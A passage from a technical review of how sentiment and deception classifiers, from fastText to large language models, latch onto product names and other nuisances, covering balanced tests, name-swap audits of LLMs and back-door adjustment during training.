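| Amazon books | 98.3 ± 0.7 | 97.6 ± 0.9 | 97.2 ± 1.2 |
| Amazon electronics | 98.8 ± 0.8 | 98.5 ± 0.8 | 98.2 ± 1.0 |
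| Amazon music | 98.7 ± 0.9 | 97.8 ± 1.0 | 96.9 ± 1.4 |

None of these figures is an accuracy, so a GU of 98.3% does not mean that fastText labelled 98.3% of the book reviews correctly.

All four means fell after filtering, but only by 0.4 to 1.8 points, and the fall was larger than the spread between splits only on music. Averages over 50 splits are fairly precise, so the falls are probably real for these products, but a smaller experiment could easily miss them. If the scores follow a bell curve, someone who compared one split before filtering with another after it would see GU rise about one time in three on Yelp or electronics.

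Bouvier and colleagues report that GU decreases as the information between text and product increases. This is true within each dataset, but not between datasets. Before filtering, the book reviews contained the least information about the product and had the lowest GU. After two rounds of filtering, they contained about as much as the unfiltered electronics reviews (2.60 and 2.62), yet GU was 97.2% for the books and 98.8% for the electronics. The electronics set was almost twice as large, and books differ from electronics in many other ways. The amount of product information is therefore a poor guide to how well a classifier will do on new products.

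In this test the probe classified each review as coming from the training half of the products or the other half. Its average accuracy was between 52% and 58%, with standard deviations of 2.3 to 5.5 points over ten splits. These figures may overstate what the probe recovered, because always guessing the half with more reviews gives an accuracy above 50%. If the number of reviews per product has a standard deviation of half its mean, that accuracy is about 53% on average. The paper doesn't report this baseline. The probe's accuracy followed no consistent pattern as filtering proceeded, whereas GU never rose.

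### What the 2019 results support

The abstract of the 2019 paper states that a simple classifier "may be badly affected by the product ID". The evidence for this is the fall in GTB. The results on unseen products suggest otherwise, and the paper describes fastText as robust to new products.

There is good evidence that fastText relies on product identity when the training data encourage it. The decline with β appears even in the unfiltered data, where the training sets are the same size at every β. The word "badly" is harder to justify without accuracies, and the harshest settings are artificial. The procedure makes half the products favour the negative label, whereas most products with thousands of reviews are probably well liked. If nearly all products favour the same label, knowing the product helps less in predicting the label than it does in these experiments. The paper doesn't report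 how biased the 50 products were before balancing, which would have indicated a realistic β.

The effect of filtering is less certain than the effect of β. The tests had no random-deletion control, so the lower scores could also come from the smaller training set or the filter's other side effects. The comparison between books and electronics gives some reason to take these alternatives seriously.

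The tests used one small classifier, fastText, and 50 popular products per dataset. They show that the effect exists and that a balanced test can reveal it, but they don't estimate its size elsewhere. With thousands of reviews per product, each character or model name appears often enough for fastText to learn a weight for it. In a catalogue where most items have only a handful of reviews, the names of single products would probably matter less, and brands or authors shared by many items would matter more. Bouvier and colleagues also wanted to test what happens when people start writing differently about a product, but had not found a suitable way to split the data.

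### Fake reviews and where they come from

Research on fake reviews, where the label is whether a review is genuine, has measured how much a nuisance can inflate reported accuracy. Many datasets combine genuine reviews copied from a shopping or travel site with fake ones that researchers paid people to write. The two classes therefore also differ in where the text comes from and whether the writer owned the product. In the terms used for target bias, β is 1.0 because the source of a review determines its label.

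Soldner, Kleinberg and Johnson (2021), in *Confounds and Overestimations in Fake Review Detection*, used smartphone reviews to separate these factors. They recruited 1,169 people through Prolific, a research recruitment site. Phone owners named the phones they had liked most and least, and wrote either honest reviews of both or reviews claiming the opposite of what they thought. Other participants wrote one positive and one negative review of phones from brands they had never owned. They could look the phones up online, but the form blocked pasted text. The researchers then collected Amazon reviews from verified buyers, matching them by phone and star rating as far as they could. The final dataset had 4,168 reviews, half of them from Amazon.

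They trained a classifier built from many randomised decision trees on word counts, grammatical categories and psychological word lists. Each comparison had equally many reviews in both groups, so guessing would be right 50% of the time:

| First group | Second group | What differs | Positive reviews | Negative reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owners, fake | Owners, genuine | Honesty | 60.3% | 69.9% |
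| Non-owners, fake | Owners, fake | Ownership | 63.4% | 58.6% |
| Owners, genuine | Amazon, genuine | Source | 88.3% | 85.2% |
| Non-owners, fake | Owners, genuine | Honesty and ownership | 66.2% | 74.2% |
| Owners, fake | Amazon, genuine | Honesty and source | 86.9% | 84.4% |
| Non-owners, fake | Amazon, genuine | All three | 88.1% | 87.3% |

Ownership added 5.9 points to the apparent accuracy on positive reviews and 4.3 on negative ones. The source added 26.7 and 14.6 points, and both together added 27.9 and 17.4. Soldner and colleagues describe the overestimation as 6% to 46%, but these are relative increases (accuracy on positive reviews rose from 60.3% to 88.1%, which is 46% higher). Guessing achieves 50%, so the classifier's advantage over guessing on positive reviews grew from 10 points to 38.

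Neither group in the third row wrote reviews to deceive, yet the classifier separated honest participants from Amazon customers about as well as it separated fake reviews from Amazon reviews. A detector trained on such data may therefore have learned little about deception. Participants wrote "smartphone" and "camera" more often, while Amazon customers used more words about other people, perhaps because they also described deliveries and customer service.

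Soldner and colleagues were surprised that classifiers were no more accurate when reviews differed in both source and honesty than when they differed in source alone. They suggest that some of the Amazon reviews may be fake, since sellers have found ways around the verified-purchase label. A simpler explanation is that dishonesty is a weak cue and adds little when source is already a strong one.

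Product identity may also explain part of the effect of the source. For 1,187 of the 2,084 Amazon reviews, the researchers found no suitable review of the same phone and used one of another phone, usually from the same brand, so the two sources cover somewhat different phones. This is unlikely to explain most of the gap, because feature selection removed 94% of single words and nearly all word pairs, including most model names.

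The experiment trained and tested each classifier on the same kind of comparison, so its figures show how much a confound raises the reported accuracy, which is different from what GTB measures. Measuring how much the confound harms a detector in use would require training on fake participant reviews and genuine Amazon reviews, then testing on fake and genuine reviews from a single source.

Researchers still use data with this flaw. Loconte, Festor and colleagues (2026), in *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection*, reviewed 289 reports from 25 years of work on detecting lies in text. Of these, 74 used datasets that combine genuine reviews from TripAdvisor with fake ones from paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. The paper's statistical model predicts an accuracy of 96.5% for data from mixed sources, compared with 62.0% to 84.7% for other kinds of data, although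 only six reports fell into the mixed category.

The type of classifier mattered much less. Predicted accuracy was 79.9% for older statistical methods, 83.4% for transformers (the neural networks behind BERT and later language models) and 78.7% for large language models, which researchers mostly used without further training. Testing on a different dataset lowered accuracy by 4.7 points. This drop is small compared with the inflation Soldner and colleagues measured, possibly because the second dataset often has the same flaw as the first.

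### Newer classifiers

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have repeated either experiment with a transformer or a large language model, or to have published a GTB or GU score for one with product ID as the nuisance. Several similar studies use a different nuisance.

In *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024) planted cues in Yelp reviews rated one to five stars. In one version, they inserted the word "honestly" into a share of reviews that rose by 25 percentage points with each star, from none of the one-star reviews to all of the five-star reviews. They trained BERT on these reviews, then tested it on reviews with the same pattern and on reviews with the pattern reversed. In other versions, the cue was one of 15 expressions meaning "honestly", a sentence naming a country or a city, a formal or casual style, or an imitation of Shakespeare or Hemingway.

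They did not use a balanced test, but its expected result follows from the other two. A cue that appears in 25% of two-star reviews in one test and 75% in the other appears in 50% on average, and the same is true for every rating. The balanced accuracy is therefore the mean of the two accuracies, which gives an approximate GTB:

| Planted cue | Same pattern | Reversed pattern | Balanced (calculated) | GTB (calculated) |
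|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Honestly" | 63.4% | 36.4% | 49.9% | 79% |
| 15 similar expressions | 63.5% | 44.8% | 54.2% | 85% |
| Country or city | 65.0% | 38.1% | 51.6% | 79% |
| Formal or casual style | 60.8% | 41.5% | 51.2% | 84% |
| Shakespeare or Hemingway | 60.4% | 33.3% | 46.9% | 78% |

These values show that BERT's pretraining did not stop it from relying on a strong shortcut. They cannot replace the missing values on product identity, because a planted cue is cleaner than the scattered product details in real reviews and the task has five labels instead of two.

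The result for countries and cities also matters for unseen products. None of the place names in the test had appeared in training, yet reversing the pattern lowered BERT's score by 27 points. BERT had evidently learned to associate countries in general with high ratings. Unlike fastText, a pretrained model might therefore apply what it learned about one group of products to a new product that it recognises as similar. A GU test with balanced training data would not detect this.

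Zhou and colleagues also tested versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3 with 7 to 13 billion parameters, and found that larger models were not reliably more robust. In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on restaurant reviews with the link between ambiance and rating described earlier. When they reversed the link at test time, the model was less accurate than one trained without it. They had added a list of topics to each review, which made the link easier to learn.

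Real reviews can contain such links without any planted text. *Explore Spurious Correlations at the Concept Level in Language Models* (2023) reports that DistilBERT, trained on shoe reviews from Amazon and film reviews from IMDb, used the uneven ratings of reviews mentioning "style" or "music" to predict sentiment. For some severely biased topics, accuracy on reviews that mentioned the topic differed by less than three points from accuracy on the rest, because gains on one label offset losses on the other.

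Veitch and colleagues used a design closer to the target-bias test, varying the strength of the link between label and nuisance in Amazon clothing reviews. The nuisance was whether the review was favourable, and the label was either its helpfulness or whether the product was tagged as clothing. They trained BERT with a bias of 0.7 and tested it on data where the link weakened and then reversed. Accuracy fell steeply in both versions. For helpfulness, it was worse than chance when the test data had a bias of 0.8 in the opposite direction. In that version, they changed the link by adjusting how many votes a review needed to count as helpful, separately for favourable and unfavourable reviews. This also changed what the label meant, which probably explains part of the fall.

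The closest successor to the fake-review study uses arguments instead of reviews. In *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?*, Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger (2025) asked people to argue for statements such as "camels store water in their hump", and counted an argument as deceptive if its writer did not believe it. Honest and deceptive texts came from the same task and the same pool of people. Transformers trained on these texts performed at about chance on new topics. So did large language models, including GPT-4o, apart from results that came from labelling nearly every text deceptive. A trained transformer had an F1 score of almost 0.8 on an older dataset of opinions.

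Velutharambath and colleagues attribute such earlier successes largely to regularities in how researchers collected the data. Their experiment cannot establish this, because people may leave fewer traces of dishonesty when arguing about camels than when lying about their own opinions. Soldner and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by keeping the subject the same and changing one factor at a time, but nobody has yet tested a large language model on their six comparisons.

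## Testing a finished model by changing names in the text

People who use a large language model as a classifier cannot resample its training text, so they cannot set β. The model has also already learned to associate products with praise or criticism. In October 2026, Parikh asked 102 models about brands in 42 categories (*How Language Models Learn Taste*, 2026). The models most often answered Nike when asked to name a running shoe brand, but Brooks when asked to recommend some and pick one. The most common answers to the two kinds of request differed in 26 of the 42 categories.

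Access to the training data might not help. Parikh compared successive training stages of three openly documented models. The probability of the recommended brand rose by 11 to 24 percentage points during preference optimisation, in which a model learns from pairs of answers, one marked as better. A search of 260,000 such pairs for one model found only three in which the better answer named the brand, so there was almost nothing to resample. Parikh measured recommendations, so the study does not show whether such preferences affect how a model labels a review.

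An analyst can still replace or mask the product's name in a review, leave the rest of the text unchanged, and measure the change in the predicted label or its probability.

### What a swap holds fixed

Ideally, a classifier's prediction stays the same when only the product changes, a condition called counterfactual invariance and written f(X(s)) = f(X(s′)). Veitch and colleagues conclude that nobody can check this condition directly, because each review exists for only one product. They treat edits as a way to produce some of the missing versions. In one of their examples, changing "tasty Mexican food" to "tasty Indian food" should not affect the predicted sentiment.

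Changing a product's name in a review is a crude substitute for changing the product. If "Canon" becomes "Nikon", the review still describes Canon's menus and lens mount. The test therefore measures only the effect of the name, and a model that identifies the camera from other details can pass while still relying on the product's popularity.

A name also carries information about price, category and era, so swapping it can change the true label, and a prediction that changes as a result may be correct. "The two-megapixel camera is amazing" is plausible praise for an early mobile phone, but sounds sarcastic if the phone's name is changed to that of a current one. "The Rolls-Royce of kettles" is a compliment, but becomes an insult if "Rolls-Royce" is replaced with the name of a cheaper car. "After a week I went back to my Canon" is a complaint in a review of a Nikon, but makes little sense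 if the reviewed camera becomes a Canon too.

### A procedure with controls

Suppose an analyst wants to know whether a model labels camera reviews differently depending on the camera's name.

1. Select reviews whose sentiment does not depend on the name. Leave out comparisons with rival products and facts that are true of only one camera.
2. Replace the brand, the model name and anything else that names the product, such as trademarked features and web addresses, with placeholders.
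3. Choose real names from the same category, price range and period, some from well-liked products and some from disliked ones.
4. Add several invented names. Search for each one online, and check whether the model recognises it.
5. Ask people who do not know the purpose of the test to rate the sentiment of each version. Drop reviews whose rating changes with the name.
6. Put every name into every review, with the same instructions to the model each time, and run some unchanged texts twice.
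7. Ask the model to guess the product from the text with placeholders, to find out how much the other details reveal.

This table shows invented results for 200 positive and 200 negative reviews:

| Name in the text | Correct on positive reviews | Correct on negative reviews | Labelled positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-liked camera | 97% | 89% | 54% |
| Disliked camera | 91% | 95% | 48% |
| First invented name | 93% | 93% | 50% |
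| Second invented name | 94% | 93% | 50.5% |
| "This camera" | 95% | 93% | 51% |

Overall accuracy is 93% with either real name, so reporting it alone would hide the effect. Accuracy is 96% on reviews where the name agrees with the label and 90% on reviews where it conflicts, a gap of six points. Differences in difficulty cannot explain the gap, because both names appear in the same 400 reviews. The two invented names differ by only half a point, which suggests that an arbitrary change of name has little effect.

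Using the same reviews for both names also makes the estimate more precise. Suppose that, in 400 reviews, replacing the disliked name with the well-liked one changes 26 predicted labels from negative to positive and two from positive to negative. The net change is 24 labels, or six percentage points, with a standard error of 1.3 points. With a separate set of 400 reviews for each name, the standard error would be about 3.5 points.

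The number of changed labels depends on how many reviews are ambiguous. A name that adds 0.5 to the log-odds of a positive label raises a probability of 50% to 62%, but one of 95% only to 97%. A model may therefore keep the same labels throughout a test set of emphatic reviews, even if it would mislabel many lukewarm ones. Reporting the average change in probability or log-odds alongside the labels shows the name's effect even when no label changes.

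### Sentiment towards named politicians

The largest published swap tests of sentiment use the names of people and companies. Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu (2025), in *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification*, put the names of 1,319 politicians into 450 sentences from European news, split equally between negative, neutral and positive. Seven models, including Llama 3 70B and GPT-4o-mini, then classified the sentiment towards the politician in six languages, producing nearly 25 million predictions.

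Elbouanani and colleagues measured inconsistency as the entropy of the labels a sentence receives across all names, averaged over the sentences. It is zero if changing the name never changes the label. A sentence labelled positive with 90% of the names and neutral with the rest contributes 0.47 bits. The measure does not depend on which names receive which label, so it cannot distinguish a preference from arbitrary variation. To detect preferences, they averaged the labels by political alignment.

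All 42 combinations of model and language were inconsistent. Left-wing, centre-left and centrist politicians received more positive labels, while right-wing and far-right politicians received more negative ones. These differences were larger in Llama 3 70B and Qwen 72B than in their versions with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Across models, the average score was −0.81 for Adolf Hitler, −0.28 for Marine Le Pen and +0.12 for Jacinda Ardern, apparently on a scale from −1 to +1.

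The researchers then gave every politician a fictional counterpart of the same gender, birth year and country. Inconsistency fell, accuracy rose slightly in most cases, and the differences between political alignments largely disappeared. Averages for fictional names ranged from −0.06 to +0.04. Models still rated women's names slightly higher than men's, and Russian and other non-Western names lower, so invented names can also carry associations.

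Two details of the design make the results for individual politicians harder to interpret. The sentence filter removed titles and events that fit only one person, but it let through a sentence recommending that Mussolini and Hitler "develop closer ties". A human reader might judge that sentence differently with another name in Mussolini's place. The prompt also contained nine labelled examples. The only one about Le Pen was negative, as were two of the three about Angela Merkel, so the prompt linked some names to a label. That link cannot explain the scores of the many politicians whom the examples did not mention.

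### An audit of companies

In a larger audit, *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*, Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026) tested 16 open-weight models on 12 tasks using the names of 984 politicians, 1,200 companies and a list of countries, collecting 1.9 billion predictions in total. A language model wrote about 1,000 sentences per task, worded so that the correct label was clear whatever the name. To check these artificial sentences, Elbouanani et al. compared their scores with scores from real texts. For sentiment in English financial texts, the correlation was 0.94 for the base version of Llama 3 70B and 0.80 for the version trained to follow instructions.

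Google had the highest score of any company (+0.82), followed by Microsoft (+0.69), while the Venezuelan oil company PDVSA had the lowest (−0.59). Western companies averaged +0.045 and companies from the Global South −0.023. A company's name can help it in one task and harm it in another, so results from one task do not reliably predict results from others. Financial companies scored +0.103 when the task was to judge product or service quality, but −0.139 when it was to detect regulatory violations. For agricultural companies, the corresponding scores were −0.079 and +0.101.

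To compute these scores, Elbouanani and colleagues measured how many standard deviations a name's result lay from the average over all names in each sentence, and then averaged over the sentences. The scores therefore don't measure how much the probabilities change. A model whose probabilities move by ten points when the name changes can get the same scores as one whose probabilities move by a tenth of a point. A high score means that a name shifts the predictions in the same direction in most sentences.

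Because of this, the higher average size of the scores for larger models (0.105, against 0.076 for smaller ones) may only mean that larger models rank the names more consistently. The 2025 study of politicians is better evidence that the effect itself grows with model size, because it averaged the labels without rescaling them. Neither audit includes the strongest models of 2026.

### Masking company names in financial texts

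Finance researchers mask company names for a related reason. If a model's training data includes how a company's shares later performed, this may influence how it interprets an old report. According to *Anonymization and Information Loss* (2025), some studies replace the company's name with a placeholder such as "FIRM_1", while others also paraphrase the whole text to remove indirect clues. Masking can also remove relevant information, since the same announcement may be worse news from a retailer close to bankruptcy than from a healthy one.

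*Evaluating Company-specific Biases in Financial Sentiment Analysis using Large Language Models* (Nakagawa, Hirano and Fujimoto, 2024) tested seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each model rated passages from Japanese companies' financial results from 1 (bad) to 5 (good), once with the company's name in the instructions and once without. The paper defines bias as the difference between the two ratings. But its sample passage mentions "the Nissan Group", so leaving the name out of the instructions did not always hide it. If a model recognises the company in both versions, the difference understates the effect.

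*Multidimensional Views Behind Target-Price Revisions* (2026), a study of share analysts' reports from November 2026, has a more careful design. Its primary version masks the company's name and ticker as well as statements about the analyst's target price. Three other versions mask only the company, only the target price, or nothing. Comparing the four can separate the effect of the name from that of an explicit verdict in the text. An equivalent test for product reviews would mask the product's name and phrases such as "five stars from me" separately.

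### Brand names in product recommendations

In 2026, tests that change product names have mostly measured which products a model recommends. Monaco, Lenti and Pierri (2026), in *The Popular Get More Popular*, gave four models, including GPT-5.5, 24 shopping questions for the Italian market with five product pages each. They changed the names on one page and no other words. The page's average rank was 3.21 with the true brand and product names and 3.65 with invented ones. The product name accounted for 0.14 of the 0.44-position difference, and the brand for 0.30.

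Fifteen of the questions could also be tested with real products of the same category from two other brands. Products from a brand better known than the original ranked 0.27 positions above the invented product, and those from a less known brand ranked 0.29 above it. A real brand's fame made no detectable difference, but being invented lowered a product's rank. An invented name is therefore not a neutral baseline. A review may score lower with an invented name than with a popular one because the name is unfamiliar, so the main comparison should be between real names.

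Monaco and colleagues also masked all names on the page and asked the models to identify the brand. The models were right 38% of the time. This rate is an upper bound on how often they recognised the brand during the ranking task, which did not ask them to guess, and it showed no relationship with the size of the brand effect.

The effect of a name can depend on how much other evidence is available. In *Incumbent Advantage* (Chu and Hou, 2026), the name acted mainly as a tiebreaker. When three models were offered one real skincare brand and nine fictional ones with identical ratings, prices and descriptions, they recommended the real brand in all 670 trials. In pairwise comparisons, a fictional brand needed a rating only about 0.075 stars higher to be chosen half the time. Across 14,395 trials, ratings, prices and other product details explained 82.4% of the variation in rank, and the brand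 explained 1.2%.

If sentiment classification works the same way, names will matter most in mixed or vague reviews, so a swap test should include many of these and report their results separately. The recommendation studies cannot establish that names have this effect in sentiment classification, because a sentiment model judges a single text and does not choose between products.

### Searching for shortcuts automatically

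A swap test starts from a nuisance that the analyst has already named. UNMASK, the program that Ravuru and Srivastava published in August 2026, searches for shortcuts without being told where to look. It works as follows:

1. A language model, GPT-4o, reads batches of training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns. It writes each one as a line of code that returns true or false for any text.
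2. A second model, Qwen3-32B, checks whether the code matches the description, and the program merges duplicates.
3. The program tests whether each pattern is associated with a label, corrects for the number of tests, and repeats the test on examples it has set aside. The odds ratio must be at least 1.5 both times.
4. It checks whether the classifier predicts the associated label too often on examples where the pattern is present but the label is a different one.
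5. GPT-4o edits examples to remove the pattern but keep the meaning. The code confirms that the pattern has gone, and Qwen3-32B judges whether the true label is still the same.
6. The program compares the classifier's predictions before and after the edit. A pattern counts as exploited if removing it lowers the probability of the associated label by more than three percentage points and the change is statistically significant.

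GPT-4o proposed 625 patterns for the sentence pairs in MultiNLI, and ten reached the later steps. BERT exploited nine of them and RoBERTa six, with the same result in all three training runs. The largest effect came from the two sentences sharing more than two words. Removing this overlap lowered BERT's probability that one sentence followed from the other by 15 points. Removing words such as "not" and "never" from the second sentence lowered the probability of a contradiction by about eight points.

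The strength of an association in the data did not predict whether a classifier relied on it. The pattern with the highest odds ratio, 10, combined "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second, and neither classifier passed the threshold for relying on it. But that test had only 27 edited pairs, too few to detect a modest effect reliably.

A human reader checked 100 accepted edits and found that 94 had kept the true label. An error rate of 6% is tolerable when the effect is 15 points, but it could produce or hide an effect as small as the one in the camera example. A name-swap test therefore needs people to check every edit or a larger sample.

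#### Why the null result on sentiment leaves the question open

BERT exploited none of the 13 sentiment-word patterns that UNMASK could test on film reviews, and the average change in probability was below one point. Ravuru and Srivastava expected this, because such words express the sentiment that the classifier should detect. An edit that removes "superb" but preserves the opinion has to express the same approval in other words, so the prediction should stay the same even if the classifier relies heavily on words of praise.

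Product names had little chance of reaching the editing test. UNMASK sampled 5,000 of IMDb's 25,000 training reviews and used 70% of the sample for the first statistical test. A film with 30 reviews, the maximum, would have about six in the sample and about four in that test. All four would be positive by chance one time in 16, which is not significant even before correcting for hundreds of other tests.

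A single word pattern also describes product identity poorly, because the shortcut consists of many names, each tending to occur with a particular label, as well as plot details and technical terms that identify the product indirectly. Ravuru and Srivastava note that their program cannot find shortcuts based on topic or style, because no simple line of code expresses them.

The program did find references to groups of people when they were frequent. On toxic online comments, six of its ten patterns contained words for religions, ethnic groups or sexual orientations, and both classifiers relied on them. For products, an analyst can skip the search and write the pattern by hand, for example "contains the name of any product with mostly positive training reviews". This pattern is common enough to test, and the editing step then swaps each name for one whose training reviews mostly have the opposite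 label.

### Setting β with new examples

Swapping names measures the associations a model already has. To measure how readily the model learns new ones, the analyst can give it labelled reviews with a chosen β, either in the prompt or through fine-tuning (further training).

A prompt might contain ten reviews each of cameras A and B. At β = 0.9, nine of A's reviews are positive and one is negative, and B's are the reverse. The control prompt has five positive and five negative reviews of each camera. The model then classifies a balanced set of other reviews of A and B, and the analyst compares its accuracy on reviews that agree with the camera's majority label in the β = 0.9 prompt and on reviews that conflict with it. With ten reviews per product, β can change only in steps of 0.1, and 50 products would need 500 examples.

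Existing associations can distort the result, so the analyst should also run the prompt with the favoured labels exchanged. Suppose the gap between agreeing and conflicting accuracy is 12 points when the examples favour A and 4 points when they favour B. If the two influences simply add up:

- effect of the examples = (12 + 4) / 2 = 8 points
- existing advantage of A = (12 − 4) / 2 = 4 points

As a check, the control prompt should give a gap of about 4 points when A's label is counted as positive and B's as negative. A very different gap would mean that the influences are not additive, or that the examples affect the model in some other way.

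Mentioning a product can change how likely a model is to choose it. In *Reading Too Much into Context* (2026), five models chose between a better and a worse product, sometimes with a review of one of them in the prompt. Moving the review from the better product to the worse one raised the probability of choosing the worse one by 16.9 percentage points. Changing the review from criticism to praise raised the probability of choosing the reviewed product by only 2.2 points. Even criticism of the worse product made the models choose it more often. Every product should therefore appear equally often in the prompt, whatever the value of β, and only the labels of its reviews should vary.

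Examples in a prompt also do not necessarily displace what the model learned before. In the 2026 audit by Elbouanani and colleagues, the average size of the name scores was 0.092 with labelled examples in the prompt and 0.074 without them. Those examples were not meant to create a bias, and no published study appears to have varied the link between product and label in a prompt.

Fine-tuning allows a closer equivalent of the 2019 experiment. The analyst uses the same sampling procedure for target bias, fine-tunes one copy of the model at each β, and tests all copies on the same balanced reviews. The copy trained at β = 0.5 is the control, and testing the model before fine-tuning shows any bias it already had.

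The analyst knows each copy's β, so these copies could also show how far to trust name swaps. The gap found by swapping names should widen from one copy to the next along with the gap on unedited reviews. If the name-swap gap stays small while the gap on unedited reviews widens, the model's predictions depend on identifying details of the products that the swap leaves in place.

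## Training classifiers to rely less on the nuisance

If a balanced test or a name swap shows that a classifier relies on product identity, the analyst can change how it is trained. The available methods depend on the data. Some need a nuisance label, here the product ID, for every training review. Another needs reviews from several sources with different links between product and sentiment. A few need neither but require some knowledge or assumption about the shortcut. Nearly all these methods discard information that helps on data like the training set, so ordinary test accuracy usually falls.

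### Balancing the training set

If the product IDs are known, the simplest remedy is to discard reviews until every combination of product and label is equally common. In the biased Star Wars example, each film has 900 reviews with its favoured label and 100 with the other. Balancing keeps 100 reviews from each of the four combinations, or 400 out of 2,000. The classifier then gives "Skywalker" no weight, but it has to learn every opinion word from a fifth of the data. With two labels and equally common products, balancing keeps a fraction 2(1 − β) of the reviews, so none remain at β = 1.

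### Back-door adjustment

In 2016, Landeiro and Culotta proposed a method that keeps all the data. They borrowed a formula from causal inference, back-door adjustment, where researchers use it to estimate the effect of a treatment when a third variable influences both treatment and outcome:

p(y | x) = Σ p(y | x, z) p(z)

Here x is the text, y the label and z the nuisance, and the sum runs over all nuisance values. For products, it works as follows:

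1. Add the product to each training review as an extra input, and train a classifier to estimate p(y | x, z).
2. Calculate each product's share of the training reviews, p(z).
3. For a new review, make one prediction for every product in the training set, as if the review were about that product.
4. Average these predictions, weighted by p(z).

The classifier doesn't need to know which product a new review is about, so the method also works for products absent from training.

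In the Star Wars example, "Skywalker" is equally common in the film's positive and negative reviews. Once the classifier has the film as an input, the word adds nothing and its weight can fall to zero. The film itself contributes +2.2 to the log-odds of a positive label, the other film contributes −2.2, and "dull" contributes −1.1. For a negative review that contains both "Skywalker" and "dull":

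- as a review of the Star Wars film: 2.2 − 1.1 = +1.1, a probability of 75%
- as a review of the other film: −2.2 − 1.1 = −3.3, a probability of 4%
- average, with equal shares: 39%, so the label is negative

Without adjustment, the classifier gave this review a 75% probability of being positive. The adjusted average also depends on each product's share of the training reviews. If 80% of them were about the Star Wars film, the average would be 61% and the label would be positive. Every review would be pushed equally towards the positive label, whatever its product, so this would be a general bias rather than renewed reliance on the product. Using equal shares in the average removes this bias.

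One or two extra inputs can change the weights of thousands of words. Landeiro and Culotta used logistic regression, which adds up word weights, with a term in the loss that grows with the square of each weight. A product input with the value 1 needs a weight of 2.2 to contribute 2.2. With the value 10, it needs a weight of only 0.22, and the squared weight is a hundred times smaller. Because the smaller weight adds less to the loss, training attributes the product's popularity to this input and leaves less for the product's name. The value of the input, v, therefore controls the strength of the adjustment.

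#### Twitter users and film reviews

The Twitter task was to tell whether a user lived in New York or Los Angeles, with gender as the nuisance. It used up to 3,200 tweets from each of 6,000 users. Landeiro and Culotta varied the bias in the training and test sets independently and compared five approaches.

Without adjustment, accuracy fell from 85% to 60% as the link between gender and city differed more between the training and test data. Where accuracy had fallen to 60%, adjustment raised it to 81%. When the bias changed by 0.3 or more, balancing and adjustment with v = 10 were the most accurate methods, about 15 points above adjustment with v = 1 and about 20 points above no adjustment. When the bias did not change, adjustment with v = 10 was at most about two points less accurate than the alternatives.

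The word weights were consistent with the explanation above. In training data where 90% of the New Yorkers were men, adjustment moved the weights of words such as "makeup" and "bestie" close to zero, while "brooklyn" and "dodgers" kept most of theirs. Adjustment also corrected weights that had the wrong sign. Without it, a strong bias increased the number of words that were associated with one city overall but with the other city among men and among women separately.

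Two other approaches were less successful. One paired each user with someone of the same gender from the other city and trained the classifier to tell them apart. At large shifts, this did no better than standard training. The other predicted city and gender together and added up the probabilities for each city. It was up to 30 points worse than strong adjustment, perhaps because it had to learn more classes from the same data. With 50 products and two sentiment labels, this approach would have to learn 100 classes.

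For film reviews from IMDb, the label was sentiment and the nuisance was whether the film was a horror film. Adjustment was again the most robust, but the differences were smaller. All the methods except balancing stayed between roughly 75% and 81% over the whole range of shifts. Few of the films were horror, so a wrong association with the genre affected few reviews.

Balancing was about ten points worse than the other methods on this task. Only 5% of the positive reviews were about horror films, and half of the reviews in IMDb are positive, so positive horror reviews make up about 2.5% of the collection. Reducing all four combinations of sentiment and genre to that size would keep only a tenth of the reviews. Product data can easily have the same problem, because a well-liked product may have very few negative reviews.

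Landeiro and Culotta compared strong adjustment with standard training at 32 levels of shift across both tasks. Adjustment was significantly better at 19 of them and worse at eight, mostly where the training and test data were similar.

#### Changes that happened by themselves

The Liberals and Conservatives had swapped government and opposition in the Canadian Parliament, and the training data at first contained no Liberals in opposition and no Conservatives in government. Landeiro and Culotta added speakers from the later parliament a few at a time. With five new speakers, balancing was 5 to 15 points better than the other methods, even though a balanced set could then hold at most eight speakers. Once 58 new speakers were available, strong adjustment overtook balancing and finished about one point ahead. A few conflicting examples can therefore help more than a large dataset that has none.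 If a product's reviews were all positive until a recent fault, the analyst should collect and label new negative reviews before trying any adjustment.

In their 2018 paper, Landeiro and Culotta also used the tweets by members of Congress to measure the effect of gradual change in the link between party and topic. The unadjusted classifier's F1 score was 0.785 with no change and 0.64 at the largest change they observed. Strong adjustment scored about eight points higher at the largest change and about the same with no change.

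They also describe a way to choose v from the training data alone. The analyst draws many pairs of small training and validation sets with different biases, trains a classifier with each candidate v, and picks the one with the highest value of

mean F1 − (1/λ) × standard deviation of F1

where a smaller λ favours stable results over a high average. On the Twitter data with λ = 1, this selected v = 10.

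#### When adjustment doesn't help

The 2018 experiments with Yelp reviews are closer to the problem of product identity, because the label is sentiment and two of the nuisances describe the business. Landeiro and Culotta adjusted for the business's location (Scotland or Wisconsin) and for whether it served food or drink. This raised F1 by up to 15% when the links between these nuisances and sentiment changed, and never lowered it by more than 2%.

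Adjusting for the type of business raised the score by up to 20% when the link between business type and sentiment changed, but adjusting for the reviewer's gender lowered it slightly when the link between gender and sentiment changed. A classifier trained to predict gender from the reviews had an F1 score of only 0.64, so the sentiment classifier had little opportunity to rely on gender even without the adjustment, and adding gender as an input only gave it an irrelevant variable to fit.

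The reason can be seen in linear regression, where leaving a nuisance out of the model distorts a word's weight by the strength of the link between nuisance and label, multiplied by the strength of the link between nuisance and word. If either link is near zero, there is little to correct. Reviews often reveal the product, particularly for electronics, so adjusting for products should be more useful than adjusting for gender was on Yelp. However, Landeiro and Culotta tested only one or two nuisances with two values each. With thousands of products, the classifier has to estimate a weight for each one, often from only a few reviews.

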